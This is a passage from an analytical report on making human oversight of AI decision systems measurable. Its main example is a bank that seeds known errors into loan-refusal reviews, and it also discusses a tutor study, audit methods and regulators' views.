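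Showing reviewers more information may not help either. In another study cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described in short case histories. They chose less accurately when a wrong AI recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. The "information shown" entry should therefore list both the reasons for the score and the evidence an officer can use to contradict it.

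Drawing on earlier research, the EDPS says effective oversight requires an operator who has the means to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. It recommends sufficient time, decent working conditions, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and regular external audits. It also wants organisations to investigate the whole system after a failure instead of blaming the operator. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, it advises organisations to presume that the decisions are automated. A buyer can sensibly start from the same presumption, since the supplier can more easily produce evidence that reviewers exercise their own judgment.

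### Planting known errors

The bank cannot calculate a catch rate from ordinary records, because nobody records the errors that officers miss. It can measure the rate with seeded errors. The bank takes old files for which later evidence settled the right answer, changes the identifying details, attaches a wrong refusal to each and puts them in the normal queue unmarked. Software stops any resulting letter and tells the officer afterwards whether they caught the error. Security screeners already use a similar system called Threat Image Projection. According to the EDPS, it inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and gives the screener immediate feedback.

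Suppose the bank plants 64 errors among about 26,000 real refusals in a quarter, and officers catch 44 of the planted errors. The catch rate is 69 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly lie between 57 and 79 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish this review from one that catches 14 per cent, as Anthropic's paid testers did, but not to rank the staff. If each of the eight officers gets eight planted errors, an officer whose true catch rate is 70 per cent will still catch four or fewer in about one quarter in five, so a bank that disciplined officers on these figures would often punish them for bad luck.

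The bank should also plant correct refusals to count how often officers overturn them. Otherwise, an officer who rejected every proposal would get a perfect score.

The catch rate depends largely on which errors the bank plants. If the mistakes are obvious, such as an income with a missing zero, the rate will be misleadingly high. Officers may also learn to recognise test files, or warn each other about them. An error like the repaid debt is difficult to plant because nothing else in the file contradicts it. To test whether officers ever ask the applicant about such an error, the bank could put a telephone number in the file that reaches a tester, who plays the applicant and can send proof of repayment.

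When officers fail to correct a planted error, the bank can use Gaube and colleagues' conditions for successful monitoring and intervention to find out why. The information may have been missing from the screen, the officer may have overlooked or misread it, or the officer may have understood the problem but been unable to act. The cause matters because a better screen will not help an officer who saw the error but lacked the authority to correct it.

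The bank should also decide in advance what it will do about a poor result. The FSB generally prefers firms to set performance thresholds for AI systems before seeing the outputs, and the same reasoning applies to reviewers. For example, the bank could commit to suspending the system's proposals if the catch rate falls below 50 per cent. Without a prior commitment, it could explain away any figure, as Langer and colleagues fear.

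### What to monitor under each pattern

Seeded errors suit review before action best. The other patterns need other measures, and all of them can mislead.

| Pattern | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review before action | Catch rate on seeded errors | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| | Time per case | A file can stay open while nobody reads it |
| | Queue length | A short queue may reflect enough staff or hasty approval |
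| Review after action | Sampling rate | A large sample may include very few people from a small group |
| | Time to detection | Errors that nobody finds do not enter the average |
| | Harm reversed | Refunds are easy to count, but a lost home or job is not |
| | Faults fixed | Staff can close a fault report without removing the cause |
| Override | Use, by direction | A low rate fits both an accurate system and deferential staff |
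| | Correctness | Nobody learns how some of the rejected alternatives would have turned out |
| | Time to intervene | The figure leaves out people who never intervened |
| | Drills | People who expect a drill are more alert than usual |
| Fallback | Missed handovers | They stay hidden unless someone samples the cases the system kept |
| | Peak demand against capacity | The next peak may be higher than any in the records |
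| | Practice | Hours spent on easy cases do not prepare staff for hard ones |

Averages are especially misleading for time per case. If officers spend five seconds on half the files and just under six minutes on the rest, the average is about three minutes. The bank should report, for example, the share of files that officers closed in under 30 seconds.

Requiring people to check everything can make them rush. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

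For review after action, the EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more scrutiny of risky or low-confidence decisions. This is good advice, but it makes the sample's raw error rate misleading. Suppose the system makes 1,000 low-confidence decisions with an error rate of 10 per cent and 9,000 others with an error rate of 1 per cent. Overall, 1.9 per cent are wrong. If the bank samples 250 from each group, it can expect about 27 errors in 500 files, or 5.5 per cent. To estimate the overall rate, it has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all decisions.

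Time to detection can look worse when oversight improves. When Michigan re-examined its old fraud findings, it discovered thousands of errors that had stood for years. If the state had reported an average time to detection, the review would have raised it sharply. An organisation should therefore report how many errors it found, how old they were and how many cases it examined.

Whether an override was correct is hard to judge because the decision affects what the bank can observe. The bank learns whether a customer would repay only if an officer overrides the refusal and grants the loan. The bank could grant a small random share of the loans it would otherwise refuse and track repayment, although some of those borrowers would default and might be worse off for having borrowed. Having a second officer judge the case independently would cost less but be less conclusive.

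When the bank measures time to intervene, it should count every failure to act as a miss instead of dropping it from the average. It should run some drills unannounced and use drills to check what else stops when someone stops the system. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a meeting of bankers, technology companies and academics at which some members worried that a kill switch could impede payments across the financial system.

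A claim of fallback must include the number of cases that the system should have handed over but kept. Without that number, a drop in handovers could mean either that the system has improved or that it has become overconfident. Staffing figures should cover the worst hour, when many systems may need help at once, as Waymo's cars did.

Measures that mislead in different ways are more useful when read together. If the queue is short, officers spend several minutes on most files, and the catch rate is high, the officers are probably not approving files hastily. No single figure would be enough to support that conclusion.

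### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

An organisation can meet its sampling target and still learn little from the review. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with weekly exercises, and the tutors later read anonymised chats and commented on the assistant's behaviour. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week. At that minimum, the eight tutors would review 480 conversations in twelve weeks, about a fifth of the study's 2,493 interactions if each interaction was a separate conversation.

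The tutors found the task manageable but repetitive, and did not know whether their comments had any effect. For most of the course, the comments did not change the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to assess their quality before using them. The researchers used them once, in week nine, to revise the assistant's standing instructions so that it would explain less and give less away in its hints. Unlike a sampling rate, a measure of faults fixed would have shown that the comments were going largely unused.

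The tutors also disagreed about what counted as a fault. One noticed that they had criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another. This is a serious problem for any test of oversight, because nobody can calculate a catch rate without deciding what an error is. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can supply that standard, and that the teaching team or the system's provider must decide how the assistant should behave.

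In week nine the researchers also added several features to the tutors' software. Tutors particularly valued a filter for choosing chats and a page for sharing them with each other. The filter made the work more interesting, but if reviewers choose the chats that interest them, their findings no longer show how common errors are. An organisation could assign part of each reviewer's quota at random and let the reviewer choose the rest.

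The study covered only eight tutors, so it cannot show how common these problems are, and it examined how the tutors experienced the work rather than how many errors they caught. A bad hint in a statistics exercise also does less harm than a wrongly refused loan. But loan officers would probably be discouraged too if they were unsure of the goal and effect of their work. The bank can reduce that uncertainty with little effort by telling them which faults it fixed because of their reports.

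### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues expect tests of compliance with the AI Act to fall between two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI, has received adequate training, and has a stop button. This is quick, but it does not show that the overseer would notice an error. For example, Uber's test car in Tempe had a stop button and a trained driver, but it still hit and killed a pedestrian.

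At the other end, researchers run experiments in which overseers monitor the system for a set time. The researchers record which errors the overseers detect and whether they intervene correctly. These experiments provide real evidence of effectiveness, but they need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

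An auditor can use a checklist to verify the default, the officer's formal powers and the records in the bank's claim, because these can be inspected directly. Measuring the catch rate requires an experiment. The bank can keep the cost down by seeding errors into its ordinary queue for its own officers to review. It should repeat the test whenever an update might change the kinds of error the system makes.

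Neither method works well where people disagree about the right answer. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. The bank can plant a refusal based on a repaid debt because everyone agrees that such a refusal is wrong. Before it can judge whether the system treats two districts fairly, it has to choose and publish a standard of fairness.

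### Oversight as an excuse for a bad system

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects to relying on oversight at all. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and concluded from the research that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. The policies also do harm, because agencies adopt faulty algorithms with a false sense of security and, along with their suppliers, shift the blame for errors onto front-line staff.

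Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency must first justify in writing its use of an algorithm in the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. It may use the algorithm only after the public has reviewed the justification and the agency has obtained democratic approval.

Much of this criticism applies to claims that nobody can test. An agency that had to publish a catch rate of 14 per cent would find it hard to present its reviewers as a safeguard, and the public would have a specific figure to examine. Green's conclusion about human ability also seems too broad to hold for every task. In the Swedish screening trial, for instance, radiologists rejected many of the AI's false alarms.

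But Green is right that good oversight cannot justify a system that should not exist. The bank's twelve entries cover how officers review a refusal, but not whether a lender should use someone's postcode to predict repayment. Officers could catch every departure from the bank's rules and still apply an unjust rule. The EDPS similarly argues that organisations should reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, instead of adding a human reviewer. The decision to use a system therefore needs its own justification. In a private company the public has no vote on this, but the FSB suggests that boards could prohibit certain uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas of business.

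### Doubts among financial regulators

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop. Members of the Bank of England consortium, whose views are not the Bank's policy, had similar doubts. They expected it to become harder to keep a human in the loop as firms adopt AI agents and move them from the back office into markets. One member thought errors could become so hard to detect that firms might need to monitor a system's individual components in real time, rather than its outputs.

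These are good reasons not to demand review before action everywhere. A person cannot usefully approve every step of an agent that takes thousands of steps an hour. But a company that drops such review should state that outputs take effect without it, who is accountable for the whole process, and which actions still need approval. The FSB's examples of such actions include transactions above a certain value. It also recommends that firms define what would make them switch from one form of oversight to another, and investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes.

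Knowing which executive is responsible for lending is also not enough for the applicant. It gives her someone to blame but doesn't tell her whether anyone read her file. The bank should state both the executive's name, which the regulator needs, and the pattern of oversight, which the applicant needs.

### When the specification becomes a form

A company could fill in all twelve entries without changing its oversight. The FSB contrasts effective oversight with "tick-the-box" oversight, and a long specification may encourage the "tick-the-box" kind. If the bank promises that officers will spend six minutes on each file, they may learn to leave each file open for that long, whether or not they are reviewing it.

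A false entry is at least easier to expose than a vague sentence. If the bank writes that no letter goes out without approval, an inspector can disprove it with one unapproved letter. Companies can also make the figures harder to manipulate by letting an outsider choose the seeded errors, and by using times and queue lengths to investigate problems instead of setting them as targets. Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS describes, would also rotate the people who supervise the system, involve several people in their decisions, and publish the results of human oversight tests. The test files themselves should not be published, because staff would learn what to look for.

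Cost is a more difficult problem, and Langer and colleagues expect uncertainty about compliance to burden small businesses most. A lender with ten refusals a day would handle about 650 in a quarter. If it added 64 files with planted errors, they would make up about one file in eleven, and seeing so many wrong proposals would probably make officers more alert than usual. The company that supplies the scoring system could instead provide test files to all its customers and pool the results. That would give a reliable average, but the average could conceal a careless lender's poor results.

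Low-stakes uses need much less. For the statistics course, the university could write, "Tutors read about a fifth of the assistant's chats afterwards, and nobody checks an answer before a student sees it." That sentence gives the pattern, the default and the coverage, and a student could check whether it is true.
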